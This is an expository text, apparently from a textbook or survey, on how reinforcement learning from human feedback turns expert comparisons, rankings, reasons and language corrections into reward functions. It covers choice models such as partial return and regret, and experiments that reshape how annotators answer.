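Sorting the runs into tiers takes less effort. If two deliveries are good, two are mediocre and one is bad, the tiers imply 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 8 labels. The expert doesn't have to decide which of the two good deliveries is better, or which of the two mediocre ones, so those two pairs get no label.

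Ranking five videos at once still strains the expert's memory. In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Hwang, Lee and colleagues presented SeqRank, a method that keeps the pairwise question and reuses earlier answers. The expert compares each new run with either the previous run or the best run so far, depending on the version. The algorithm then adds every label that follows by transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C.

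Suppose five deliveries arrive in the order 40, 42, 38, 44, 36. The expert answers four queries whether each delivery is compared with the previous one or with the best so far. Comparing neighbours gives 42 over 40, 42 over 38, 44 over 38 and 44 over 36, which imply no further preferences. Comparing with the best so far gives 42 over 40, 42 over 38, 44 over 42 and 44 over 36. Since 44 beats 42, it must also beat 40 and 38, so four answers yield six labels. In long random sequences, comparing neighbours yields an average of 1.39 labels per answer, and comparing with the best so far yields 2. The expert also watches fewer clips, because each query after the first includes a run they have already seen. A batch of 100 answers requires 101 clips, instead of the 200 needed if every query showed two new runs.

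In simulated experiments on six robot-arm tasks, agents trained on ordinary pairs succeeded 66% of the time on average. Comparing each run with its neighbour barely changed this rate, but comparing it with the best so far raised the rate to 82%. The answers came from a program that always chose the run with the higher true reward, so every inferred label was correct. With a human expert, one wrong answer could produce several wrong labels. In the example above, if the expert mistakenly preferred the last delivery (36) to the best one (44), the algorithm would also rank the last delivery above those with 42, 40 and 38, giving four wrong labels.

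The researchers also ran the method with 35 people, who trained a simulated running robot. Five of them started from scratch and gave 200 answers each. Their robots earned 48% more reward with the best-so-far method than with ordinary pairs. The other 30 gave 20 answers each to improve a robot that a program had already trained. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, participants gave 2.20 to ordinary pairs, 3.00 to comparing neighbours and 3.93 to comparing with the best so far. They said it was convenient to judge each run against their favourite. This feedback is probably better evidence for the method than the label count, since it suggests that the fixed reference makes each question easier.

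### Comparing groups of runs

A single run may not show how an agent usually behaves. A careful vehicle may jolt once by bad luck, and an expert who sees only that run may conclude that the vehicle is careless. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) therefore lets people compare groups of runs, with the same priorities shared by all runs in a group.

The researchers' robot searches a simulated house for an object. They had already trained it to follow any weighting of five goals, including speed, exploration and safety, so the algorithm only had to find the weights that suited a person. Each time the person chooses one group of trajectories over another, the algorithm rules out the weights under which the rejected group would have scored higher.

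| What people compared | Number of answers | Trajectories shown | Similarity to weights set by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single runs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 |
| Single runs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 |

A similarity of 1 means that the weights are in the same proportions as the experts' weights. With the same amount of video, groups of two did far better than single runs. When other people judged the resulting behaviour, they picked the run meant for a given situation 65% of the time with groups of two and 55% of the time with single runs. Guessing would give 50%.

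Some of this difference may come from the fitting method. The algorithm fitted the single-run answers with the Bradley–Terry model but used the group answers as strict limits on the weights. Going from 20 to 50 single-run answers hardly improved the similarity (0.356 to 0.358), which is odd if the only problem was that single runs are uninformative. Separating the two explanations would require fitting both kinds of answer the same way. Group comparisons also depend on being able to produce several runs with the same priorities, which is easy with this robot but harder with an agent at the start of training.

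### How a reason separates cause from coincidence

A robot arm should pick up the larger of two cubes on a table. In every pair of clips, the larger cube is red and the smaller one blue, and the expert always prefers the clip in which the arm takes the larger cube. A reward model that gives points for size fits all these answers, but so does one that gives points for the colour red. More pairs of the same sort won't distinguish the two models. The difference appears only when the larger cube is blue and the smaller one red.

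Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, attached a reason to each answer: "because the cube is larger". A language model turns this sentence into a list of numbers that defines a direction in space. The reward model represents each trajectory as a point in the same space. It can then split a trajectory's score into a part R∥ that lies along the direction of the reason and a part R⊥ that has nothing to do with it. For a preferred trajectory A and a rejected trajectory B, the main terms of the loss are

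$$-\log P_{\parallel}(A \succ B) + \lambda\,\bigl(R_{\perp}(A) - R_{\perp}(B)\bigr)^2$$

where P∥ is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from R∥ alone and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term makes the stated reason account for the choice. The second makes everything else score the two clips equally, so that colour can't account for it. A further term stops R∥ from taking over the whole reward.

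The language model has learned the word "larger" from text, but the reward model still has to learn what "larger" looks like on a table. In the picking task the larger cube was always red, so a reward model trained only on that task could link the word to the colour and still satisfy the loss. The researchers therefore trained on several tasks at once, including one where the arm had to push the larger cube, which was always blue. The reason was the same sentence in both tasks, so one direction had to favour the preferred clip in both. A direction for size can do this, but a direction for either colour would fail in one of the tasks. Without the reasons, a model can learn to favour red when picking and blue when pushing, and still fit every answer.

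The following table shows how often reward models trained on camera images preferred the correct clip after the researchers had swapped the colours.

| What the reward model learned from | Picking, after training on two tasks | Picking, after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 17% | 53% |
| Choices, with the reason as an extra prediction | 29% | 81% |
| Choices, with the score split along the reason | 71% | 96% |

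The 17% is far below chance, which means the model had learned colour and now usually preferred the wrong cube. Reasons helped much more when the loss also prevented other features from explaining the choice. In a version of the experiment without images, removing that restriction cut the average accuracy after the colour swap from 87% to 73%.

Experts would not have to explain every answer. In the version without images, the model got 78% of the colour-swapped picking pairs right with reasons for only a quarter of its training pairs, against 54% for a model trained on picking choices alone. But in all these experiments a program supplied both the choices and the reasons, and it always gave the true reason. People may give a vague reason ("it looked better") or one made up afterwards. In this small example, it would also be easier to show the expert a few pairs with the colours swapped, but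 a reason is more useful when nobody has noticed the coincidence.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had human annotators compare 350 pairs of drives by a simulated off-road vehicle. The annotators chose the better drive and ticked tags to give their reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The researchers trained a reward model to predict both the choice and the tags, using the usual loss for choices plus 0.2 times the error on the tags. They then added the learned reward, at two different weights, to an ordinary reward for reaching the goal and trained the vehicle on the total. Three judges compared the resulting drives without knowing which version had produced them.

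| What the loss contained | Judges' preference rate, learned reward weighted 0.1 | Weighted 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices and a smoothness penalty | 68% | 82% |
| All three | 67% | 80% |

The smoothness penalty discourages rewards that are very large or that jump from one step to the next. It requires no human effort, and when it was used, the judges saw no further improvement from adding reasons. This fits the cube results, where training the model to predict the reason helped less than making the reason account for the choice. Nayak and colleagues' loss lets the model predict "safe clearance" correctly while basing the reward on something else. With 350 pairs and three judges, a small benefit from reasons could also have gone unnoticed.

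### One answer for each quality

Sometimes the expert has several reasons that favor different runs. In one experiment, a robot arm had to put toast on a plate. In one run it used its gripper, which was unhygienic, and in another it used the spatula but dropped the toast. Choosing either run as better overall would have hidden what was wrong with it.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, asked people to compare the runs separately on each quality, such as speed, hygiene and smoothness. On the toast task, the annotators wrote the names of the qualities themselves. On the other three real-robot tasks, the researchers had fixed the list in advance. The reward model takes the name of a quality as an input and returns a score for that quality, so "speed" and "fast" can share what the model has learned. The loss is the sum of the Bradley–Terry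 losses for all the qualities that the annotator judged:

$$-\sum_{k} \log P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \text{quality } k)$$

where each term uses the run that won on that quality as τ₁. If the annotator calls two runs equal on some quality, the algorithm drops that label.

The expert can say that the cobbled route is faster and the paved route is smoother. The method keeps a separate score for each quality and trains a policy that takes the desired scores as input. The user then asks for high scores when the robot runs. Someone still has to decide how much speed to give up for smoothness, but they can do so after training and change their mind later.

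Across the four real tasks, the method beat the next best one by 38 percentage points on average, with 20 attempts per method on each task. One task was to put a cube into whichever of three bowls the user wanted. A single overall score cannot express that choice, so the task favours separate scores by design. In simulation, the results were mixed. On a task that required placing two objects in the right order, separate answers led to 84% success and overall answers to 79%, a difference well within the margin of error. On another, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg, but it had seen fast examples only for the left-hand peg. With separate answers, it combined speed with the correct peg and took about 253 steps, compared with about 392 with overall answers.

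The annotator gave answers on single qualities about 1.85 times as fast as overall answers, mainly because they watched each pair of videos once and then gave several answers. But each pair took longer. On the toast task, 295 pairs produced 1,477 answers, or about five per pair. At the reported rate, five answers take about 2.7 times as long as one overall answer, so labeling the 295 pairs took about as long as giving 800 overall answers. The rival method received 1,492 overall answers on this task and still did worse. Like the labels from a ranking, the five answers are not fully independent, since a run in which the arm drops the toast will probably lose on several qualities at once.

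### Saying what to change

The expert can also describe in words how to improve one trajectory, instead of comparing two. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (2025), Hirota, Yang and colleagues showed people a single trajectory and asked what the robot should do differently. A typical answer is "move farther from the stove".

The algorithm turns the person's sentence into a comparison between the trajectory they saw and an imagined one. It represents the real trajectory as a point φ and the sentence as a direction ψ, so the imagined trajectory, which is farther from the stove, is φ + ψ. The first term of the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss for preferring the imagined trajectory to the real one. The second term accounts for what the person could have said instead. If they mentioned the stove and not the speed, the change in distance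 probably matters more to them, so the algorithm also counts φ + ψ as better than the points that other sentences would give.

The algorithm must first learn which direction "farther from the stove" corresponds to. It learns this from pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the two differ. For a kitchen robot, the researchers recorded 321 trajectories and generated the sentences from three measured features: the arm's speed, its distance from a pan and how well it picked up a spoon. If a person complains about something else, such as noise, the algorithm may not be able to use the comment. The time per answer doesn't include the time spent on this preparation.

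Ten people taught the kitchen robot with both methods, 20 queries each. They spent 11.3% less time per query with language than with comparisons, including the time to type. They also rated the robot's trajectories higher after teaching it with language. Nine people found language time-efficient, while only one found comparisons time-efficient. But more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than language (six). The time saving is small given that participants watched one video instead of two, so typing must have used up much of the time gained from watching one fewer video. Speaking would probably be faster.

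A single instruction may be enough if somebody has already defined the robot's goals and trained it to follow different priorities among them. In the house-search experiment, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues also gave ChatGPT a one-sentence description of what the user wanted and asked it for the five weights. Judges picked the intended behaviour 60% of the time, compared with 55% after 50 comparisons of single runs and 65% after 25 comparisons of groups.

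### Are ratings better than comparisons after all?

If experts can give strengths, reasons and instructions, it is worth asking again whether they could simply rate each run. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested this alongside other forms of feedback on ten simulated tasks, including walking robots and highway driving. For ratings, training makes the sum of the estimated rewards in a segment match its mark v:

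$$\left(v - \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)\right)^2$$

The experiments used the Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons. They also tested demonstrations, corrections (a better version of a segment), descriptions (a value for a group of similar situations) and comparisons between two descriptions. Each reward model learned from 10,000 segments or descriptions.

When the feedback contained no errors, several types gave competitive results, and none was best on every task. The two kinds of description generally did best, though demonstrations were ahead on a swimming task. The way the feedback was produced helps explain this ranking. A program generated all of it from the true reward, and each description gave the average true reward of a group of similar situations. An expert who could supply 10,000 such averages would have little need for an algorithm to learn the reward.

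The simulated ratings also followed a fixed standard, whereas people's standards shift. The program divided the range of returns into ten equal intervals and rated each segment by the interval its return fell in, so the same behaviour always got the same rating. The experiment can therefore show how much information ratings contain, but it leaves open whether people can provide it.

Even a rating scale that the expert uses consistently can lose information where it matters most. If returns on the delivery grid range from −10 to 44, ten equal intervals are each 5.4 points wide, so deliveries worth 44, 42 and 40 all get a 10. The vehicle would quickly learn to arrive from these ratings, but it could not learn to take the shortest route. An expert who compares two of these deliveries can still say which is better, if they can see the difference.

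One way to use human ratings more safely is to treat them as tiers and keep only their order within a session. A run rated 8 then counts as better than one rated 5 in the same hour, but the loss never compares a 9 from the first day with a 4 from three hundred runs later. This discards the sizes of the differences, but the expert can still judge one video at a time, and five rated runs can yield up to ten pairwise labels.

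## What does a choice reveal about the expert's goal?

To learn from an answer, an algorithm needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how the answer depends on the expert's reward function. Most of the Bradley–Terry losses described so far score each trajectory by the sum of its rewards. With short clips, this assumes that the expert adds up what the vehicle gains and loses in each clip and ignores where it is heading. If people judge clips differently, the algorithm can infer the wrong goal even when they answer carefully and honestly.

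### Three ways to score a segment

Three choice models use the Bradley–Terry formula and differ only in f(σ), the score that they give to a segment σ. The partial-return model, which Christiano and colleagues popularised and most later work has adopted, uses the partial return:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t$$

The other two models also use V\*(s), the highest expected return that the agent can still earn from state s. The regret model, which Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022, compares this with Q\*(s, a), the highest expected return if the agent first takes action a. The difference is the cost of choosing a instead of the best action. Regret is the sum of these costs over the segment, and less regret means a higher score:

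$$f(\sigma) = -\sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\bigr]$$

The third model scores a segment by the change in expected return, which is what the agent earned plus the change in its prospects between the first state s₀ and the last state sₙ:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

Suppose the delivery vehicle is five moves from its destination, so it can still earn 50 − 5 = 45 points. In one segment it moves two cells closer, and in another it moves two cells away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each half the time.

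The regret model instead predicts that people will choose the first segment 98% of the time. Both moves in that segment are the best available, so its regret is 0. In the second segment, the first move loses a point and leaves the vehicle six moves away, where it can earn at most 44. Q\* is therefore −1 + 44 = 43, which is 2 less than 45. The next wrong move adds another 2 points of regret, for a total of 4.

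The change in expected return is −2 + 47 − 45 = 0 for the first segment and −2 + 43 − 45 = −4 for the second. These are the regrets with the sign reversed. The two models agree in every deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result, because Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) then equals rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁) and the values of the states in the middle of the segment cancel out.

All three models make the same predictions for complete runs from the same starting point in a deterministic environment. Nothing follows a finished run, so V\* is 0 at the end, and both runs have the same V\* at the start. Deliveries worth 44 and 40 therefore differ by 4 points whichever score the algorithm uses. The assumed model matters when experts compare short clips, because the consequences of an action may come after the clip ends. Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars near a brick wall, where one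 is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet and the other escapes a crash with a scrape. The partial-return model favours the first car, because the scrape is the only penalty within the clips.

### Good decisions and good luck

The regret and change-in-expected-return models can disagree when chance affects the result. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 points and has a 1% chance of paying 100. Buying it loses 1 point on average, so it is better not to buy. The regret of buying is 1 point whether the ticket wins or loses.

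A second example separates all three models. The vehicle is again five moves from its destination. It can drive one cell closer or use one move to enter a one-way tunnel that is equally likely to come out one move or eleven moves from the destination. After the tunnel it can expect to earn (49 + 39) / 2 = 44 points, so entering has a Q\* of 43 and a regret of 2.

| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
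|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Losing ticket | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Winning ticket | 98 | 1 | 98 |
| One move closer by road | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tunnel, near exit | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tunnel, far exit | −1 | 2 | −7 |

If the expert compares a winning ticket with no ticket, the regret model predicts that they will choose no ticket 73% of the time, while the partial-return and change-in-expected-return models predict that they will choose the winning ticket almost every time. If the expert compares the road with a tunnel trip that ended at the near exit, the partial-return model predicts an even split, the regret model predicts that they will choose the road 88% of the time, and the change-in-expected-return model predicts that they will choose the tunnel 95% of the time.

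Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, and that training and the interface influence which one they judge. The algorithm's model of the expert has to match what the expert judged. If an expert chooses the winning ticket because it won, an algorithm that assumes choices are based on regret will treat the choice as evidence that buying tickets is a good decision.

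### How people chose on the delivery grid

To test the models on people, researchers have to know the reward function those people are using, so Knox and colleagues taught it to them. Their full delivery task adds several features to the simple version. Hitting a sheep loses 50 points and ends the run, each move on a brick street loses 2 points, coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. The researchers described the points as dollars gained or lost and let people drive the vehicle on practice maps. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments from one 10 × 10 map.

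The researchers dropped "can't tell" answers. They also removed people who did poorly on questions about the rules or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

| Choice model | Average loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| 50% for every pair | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret described the answers better, but neither model predicted them very well. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the observed answer a probability of about 57%, and a loss of 0.62 to about 54%. No model could have brought the loss close to zero, because the loss on each "same" answer is at least 0.69.

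A second analysis gives more direct evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a segment. The researchers grouped pairs that had the same difference in partial return, so partial return can't explain why choices vary within a group. In the two groups that were large and varied enough to test, people tended to choose the segment that improved the vehicle's prospects more, with correlations of at least 0.3. They probably judged this by eye, since the researchers designed the task so that the best route was hard to work out from most cells.

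The choice model also affected the learned rewards. The researchers divided the answers into sets of different sizes, learned a reward function from each set, and computed the best policy for it. With about 18 to 90 answers per set, the regret model more often produced a near-optimal policy under the true reward. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model's policies were nearly always slightly better. On this task, the better choice model mainly reduced the number of answers needed.

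Because the result of every move was certain, the experiment can't show whether people care about regret or about the change in expected return. The participants had also just learned a list of dollar values, so they may judge clips differently from experts who have only a rough idea of what they want.

### Which rewards the answers can identify

Knox and colleagues collected some of their answers solely to help the partial-return model, because without those answers it produced policies worse than moving at random. The comparison would have been less close without this extra data.

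Under the partial-return model, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices between segments of equal length. Suppose an algorithm estimates that each move earns 1 point when it actually loses 1. Every three-move segment then scores 6 points too high, but the difference between any two stays the same, so the model predicts the same choices. The best policy changes, however, because a vehicle that gains a point per move can earn more by driving forever than by arriving.

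The extra pairs solve this problem because one segment in each pair ends the run before its third move. That segment has fewer steps, so the added constant no longer cancels out. Making every run the same length also solves the problem, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often do it.

The regret model doesn't need such pairs, because a constant that changes which moves are best also changes the regrets and so the predicted answers. Knox and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which doesn't hold for the partial-return model. If people answer according to regret, and the algorithm has unlimited answers about every possible pair of segments, any reward function that best fits those answers has the same optimal policies as the true one.

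When outcomes depend on chance, choices may also fail to reveal the expert's goal. Suppose a safe action earns 0 points, while a gamble is equally likely to lose 10 points or win a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. An expert who judges only results, and never makes a mistake, says in both cases that winning is better than playing safe and playing safe is better than losing. An expert who judges decisions prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9. The first expert would be more informative if they answered less consistently when two options were close in value, because the rate of inconsistent answers would then reveal how close the options were.

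The drawback of the regret model is the computation it needs. V\* depends on the reward function, which the algorithm is still learning. In principle, the algorithm has to solve the whole task again whenever its estimate of the reward function changes. Knox and colleagues used an approximation based on a set of policies prepared in advance, but it was still slower than the partial-return method, and the loss fluctuated during training. Their reward function had only six features, so these problems could be worse on a larger task. Contrastive preference learning, a later method, avoids the repeated computation by learning a policy directly from regret-based answers.

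### What happens if the algorithm mistakes regret for reward?

Most algorithms assume that people choose between trajectories by partial return, although the delivery data suggest that regret describes their answers better. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out the consequences of this mismatch in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

An algorithm that assumes partial return assigns each action a number so that the sums over segments explain people's choices. If they choose by regret, the number that fits is the action's optimal advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. On open streets, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has −2. The algorithm treats these advantages as rewards and trains an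 agent to maximise their sum.

If the learned advantages are exact, mistaking them for rewards does no harm. The highest possible total is 0, and the agent reaches it only by never making a wrong move, so the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward. The mistake can also speed up training, because the agent gets feedback on each move immediately instead of at the end of the run. In simulations, an agent trained on the learned advantages needed less experience than one trained on the true reward. This may be why algorithms that assume partial return have worked well even though the assumption describes people poorly.

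In practice the numbers contain errors, and the undetectable constant can again change the agent's behaviour. Suppose every number is 1.5 too high, so that a move towards the destination earns 1.5 points and a move away loses 0.5. A vehicle that shuttles between two cells then gains 1 point per cycle, so it can collect points indefinitely by never arriving. A designer's badly chosen bonus can cause the same behaviour, but here it comes from the error in the numbers. If the numbers are too low, every loop loses points, and the agent tries to end the run even when the task requires it to continue.

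The 2023 study compared this use of the numbers with a simpler one, in which the agent takes the action with the highest number in each state without adding any numbers up. Adding a constant to every number can't change that choice. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the agent could gain points by going round in a loop. As a partial remedy, they included steps with a reward of 0 after the end of a run in the training data, which moved the numbers for the best actions closer to 0.

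The simpler approach is safe only if people answer by regret. If they answer by partial return, the learned numbers are ordinary rewards, and choosing the highest one at each step ignores later rewards. On the delivery grid, every ordinary move would have a value of −1, so the values would give a vehicle several cells from its destination no basis for choosing a direction.

### What the expert believes

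An expert can judge a decision only by what they think will follow from it, so their choice between two trajectories depends on their beliefs about the environment as well as their goal.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. One segment takes the robot one step to the left edge, and the other takes it two steps towards the treasure. An expert prefers the first segment because they wrongly believe that a robot that leaves on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. An algorithm that knows the true map and assumes the expert chooses the segment with less regret will infer that the expert values something at the left edge.

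Their solution is to let the algorithm learn the expert's beliefs too. They score a segment by its bootstrapped return:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t + V(s_n)$$

Here V(sₙ) is what the expert expects, rightly or wrongly, to follow the segment. The algorithm estimates both the reward r and the expectation V. In the treasure example, V absorbs the expert's mistake and is high at the left edge, while r still rewards only the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, if the expert's comparisons are consistent with a single set of expectations about the future, any reward function that fits them in this way also ranks complete futures as the expert would. The proof assumes error-free preferences between all possible segments. Marklund and Van Roy also report simulations in which their method recovered the reward from noisier choices based on false beliefs.

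The same separation matters when the expert's beliefs are correct. Marklund and Van Roy point out that a chess player may often prefer sequences that capture the opponent's queen, but only because capturing it helps them win. An agent should learn to value winning rather than capturing the queen. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same choice model.

Experts also have beliefs about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but an expert who prefers it for that reason may be training a car that will drive imperfectly and go off the cliff.

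A similar choice can arise on the delivery grid. Suppose the vehicle can drive past a sheep and arrive in six moves, or avoid it and arrive in eight. The short route saves 2 points, but hitting the sheep is about 100 points worse than arriving. The short route is better only if the vehicle hits the sheep on fewer than about one run in fifty. The regret model assumes the expert imagines perfect driving and so prefers the short route.

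Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect driver in the regret formula with the driver the expert imagines. In their simulations, the trained agent usually did best when the imagined driver was close to what the agent could become after training, and assuming a perfect driver was often a mistake. In an experiment with people, changing participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed which segments they preferred. An expert who says that the longer route is better may therefore value caution, or may just doubt the vehicle's driving.

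### Changing the answers to fit the model

When a choice model doesn't match people's answers, researchers can look for a better model or try to bring the answers closer to the current one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tried the second approach in a series of experiments, most of which used the delivery task. In all of them, people learned the reward function beforehand. In the first four, one group received help or wording designed to make them answer by partial return, a second group received the equivalent for regret, and a control group received neither.

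In the first experiment, two of the three groups saw extra numbers next to the clips. The partial-return group (39 people) saw each clip's "score". The regret group (43 people) saw its "opportunity cost" and the two figures used to calculate it. The control group (42 people) saw only the clips. Everyone answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody was told to use the numbers. This experiment tests whether people can be influenced at all, since an interface can display these numbers only if somebody has already written the reward function.

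The second experiment used lessons instead, with ten people per group and 50 pairs per person. One group learned to work out the "score so far", which is the partial return. The other learned to work out the "biggest possible final score", which adds the most the vehicle could still earn. When two segments start in the same place on a deterministic map, as they did here, the one with the higher possible final score also has the lower regret. Both groups practised on 18 pairs and received feedback on the last 12. They then had to say which path had the higher value of the score they had learned, whereas the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?". Any effect could therefore come from the lessons, the question or both.

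In the third experiment, ten people per group took the same lessons on the delivery grid but then made comparisons in a spaceship game with different rewards. The fourth experiment, with nine people per group, changed only the question. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

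The table shows the percentage of answers that each model predicted correctly, first for the control group and then for the group that the researchers tried to move towards that model.

| Experiment | Partial return: control → influenced | Regret: control → influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Lessons, same task | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Lessons, new task | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
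| Question only | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Regret predicted the control group's answers better than partial return did in all four experiments. This supports the 2022 result, although largely the same researchers ran both studies, mostly using the same delivery task.

All four attempts to move people towards partial return had a statistically significant effect. For regret, only the displayed numbers and the lessons on the same task did. This may be because people's choices already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

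The researchers also suggest that learning to compute regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), people in the new-task experiment rated staying focused at 2.4 after the regret lessons and 1.2 after the partial-return lessons. The difference is significant, but 2.4 is still fairly easy, so fatigue may not be the main reason. The regret group was also less confident in computing regret (4.6 out of 7) than the partial-return group was in computing partial return (6.0). The researchers propose teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead, since the control groups seemed to do something similar without lessons.

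The answers matter mainly for the rewards an algorithm can learn from them. In seven of the eight comparisons in the table, the influenced answers led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's answers did. The exception was partial return after lessons on the same task. The data contained too few pairs in which one segment ended early, so the algorithm had trouble with the undetectable constant. Adding 50 such pairs, labelled by a program, improved the results. Regret lessons led to better rewards on the new task even though the answers didn't fit the regret model any better. This is odd if a better fit is what improves the rewards, and it may be due to chance.

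A fifth experiment added tunnels with random exits to the delivery grid, so that regret and the change in expected return were no longer the same. Each group had ten people. The question intended for regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and the one intended for the change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question significantly changed how well the answers fit its intended model. The second question instead made the answers fit the regret model significantly better.

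All but the first of these experiments involved few people. The statistical tests compared individual answers, but each person gave about 50, so one or two people with unusual habits could affect a whole group's results. The researchers also excluded many participants for poor understanding or inattention, including 33 of 60 in the question experiment. In the same-task lessons experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Perhaps the regret lessons also taught people the task better, but the uneven exclusions may have made the groups less comparable.

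### Clarifying a judgement or steering it

The researchers argue that their methods change how people choose between trajectories without changing what they want. In these experiments, they could check the result against the reward function they had taught participants. With a real expert, the reward function is unknown, so nobody can check whether an instruction has clarified the expert's judgement or replaced it.

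The question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" specifies which part of the situation to judge, but leaves the expert to decide which outcomes are good. If the algorithm then assumes that the expert compared partial returns, its interpretation matches the question. By contrast, an instruction to put speed before smoothness supplies part of the goal, as Christiano and colleagues' instructions for the hopping robot did.

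Teaching people to compute a score can blur this distinction. To compute the "score so far", they need to know that a coin is worth 1 point and a sheep is worth −50. An expert without these values can't compute it, and anyone who provides them has already written the reward function. The new-task experiment doesn't avoid this problem, because people learned the spaceship game's rewards before they compared any trajectories. It shows that people can apply a rule to new rewards, but not that they can apply it to a goal they have never put into numbers.

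After the same-task lessons, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average rating was 6.3 in the regret group and 4.2 in the partial-return group, so people in the partial-return group were probably often choosing segments that they did not think were better. This is a problem only if somebody later reuses the labels as a record of what people prefer, rather than as answers to a narrow question about the score.

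Researchers could also ask both kinds of question and keep the answers separate, because together the answers contain more information about the expert's goal than either kind does alone. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* illustrates this with the lottery example. Answers about outcomes show that winning is better than losing, and answers about decisions show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

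A preference label therefore seems closer to a survey answer, which depends on the wording, the instructions and who is answering, than to a direct observation of what somebody wants. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) make this argument about training language models and find that current practice falls short of survey research standards, for example on whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure and on which population the respondents represent. They also compare the process to content moderation, because the instructions to raters help determine which behaviour the finished system will allow. People may answer strategically too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites studies in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach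 it a norm.

Survey researchers usually test several wordings on a small group before the main study. For its question-only experiment, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead used questions that the research team proposed and selected by ranked-choice vote. A trial with participants might have shown earlier that asking about "better decision-making" changed little, and in the tunnel experiment it might have identified the question that moved people towards the wrong model.

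## How are comparisons turned into a reward function?

After the designer picks a choice model, an algorithm searches for a reward function that makes the expert's answers likely. The standard method assumes that people choose by partial return. It scores every step, adds up the scores in each segment, turns the difference between the two totals into a probability that the expert prefers one segment, and adjusts the scores to make the recorded answers more probable. A method that assumes people choose by regret uses a different score but is otherwise the same.

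### From step scores to a loss

The reward model r̂(s, a) gives a number to each state and action. These numbers are arbitrary at first. For two segments, the algorithm computes

$$R_i = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^i, a_t^i) $$

The Bradley–Terry model then turns the gap between the two sums into P, the probability that the expert prefers the first segment. The sums have no discount factor, so a reward counts the same wherever it comes in the segment. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

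The cross-entropy loss compares P with the expert's answer, stored as (μ₁, μ₂):

$$L = -\mu_1 \log P - \mu_2 \log(1 - P)$$

Suppose the three moves in one delivery clip have scores of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and those in another have 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The totals are 3 and 2, so P is 0.731. Training uses gradient descent, which moves each score in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope. The push on the first clip's total is μ₁ − P, and the second clip's total gets an equal push in the opposite direction.

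| Expert's answer | Loss | Push on the first score | Push on the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | 0.313 | +0.269 | −0.269 |
| Second is better | 1.313 | −0.731 | +0.731 |
| Tie | 0.813 | −0.231 | +0.231 |

An answer that the model already considers likely changes little, while an unexpected one changes a lot.

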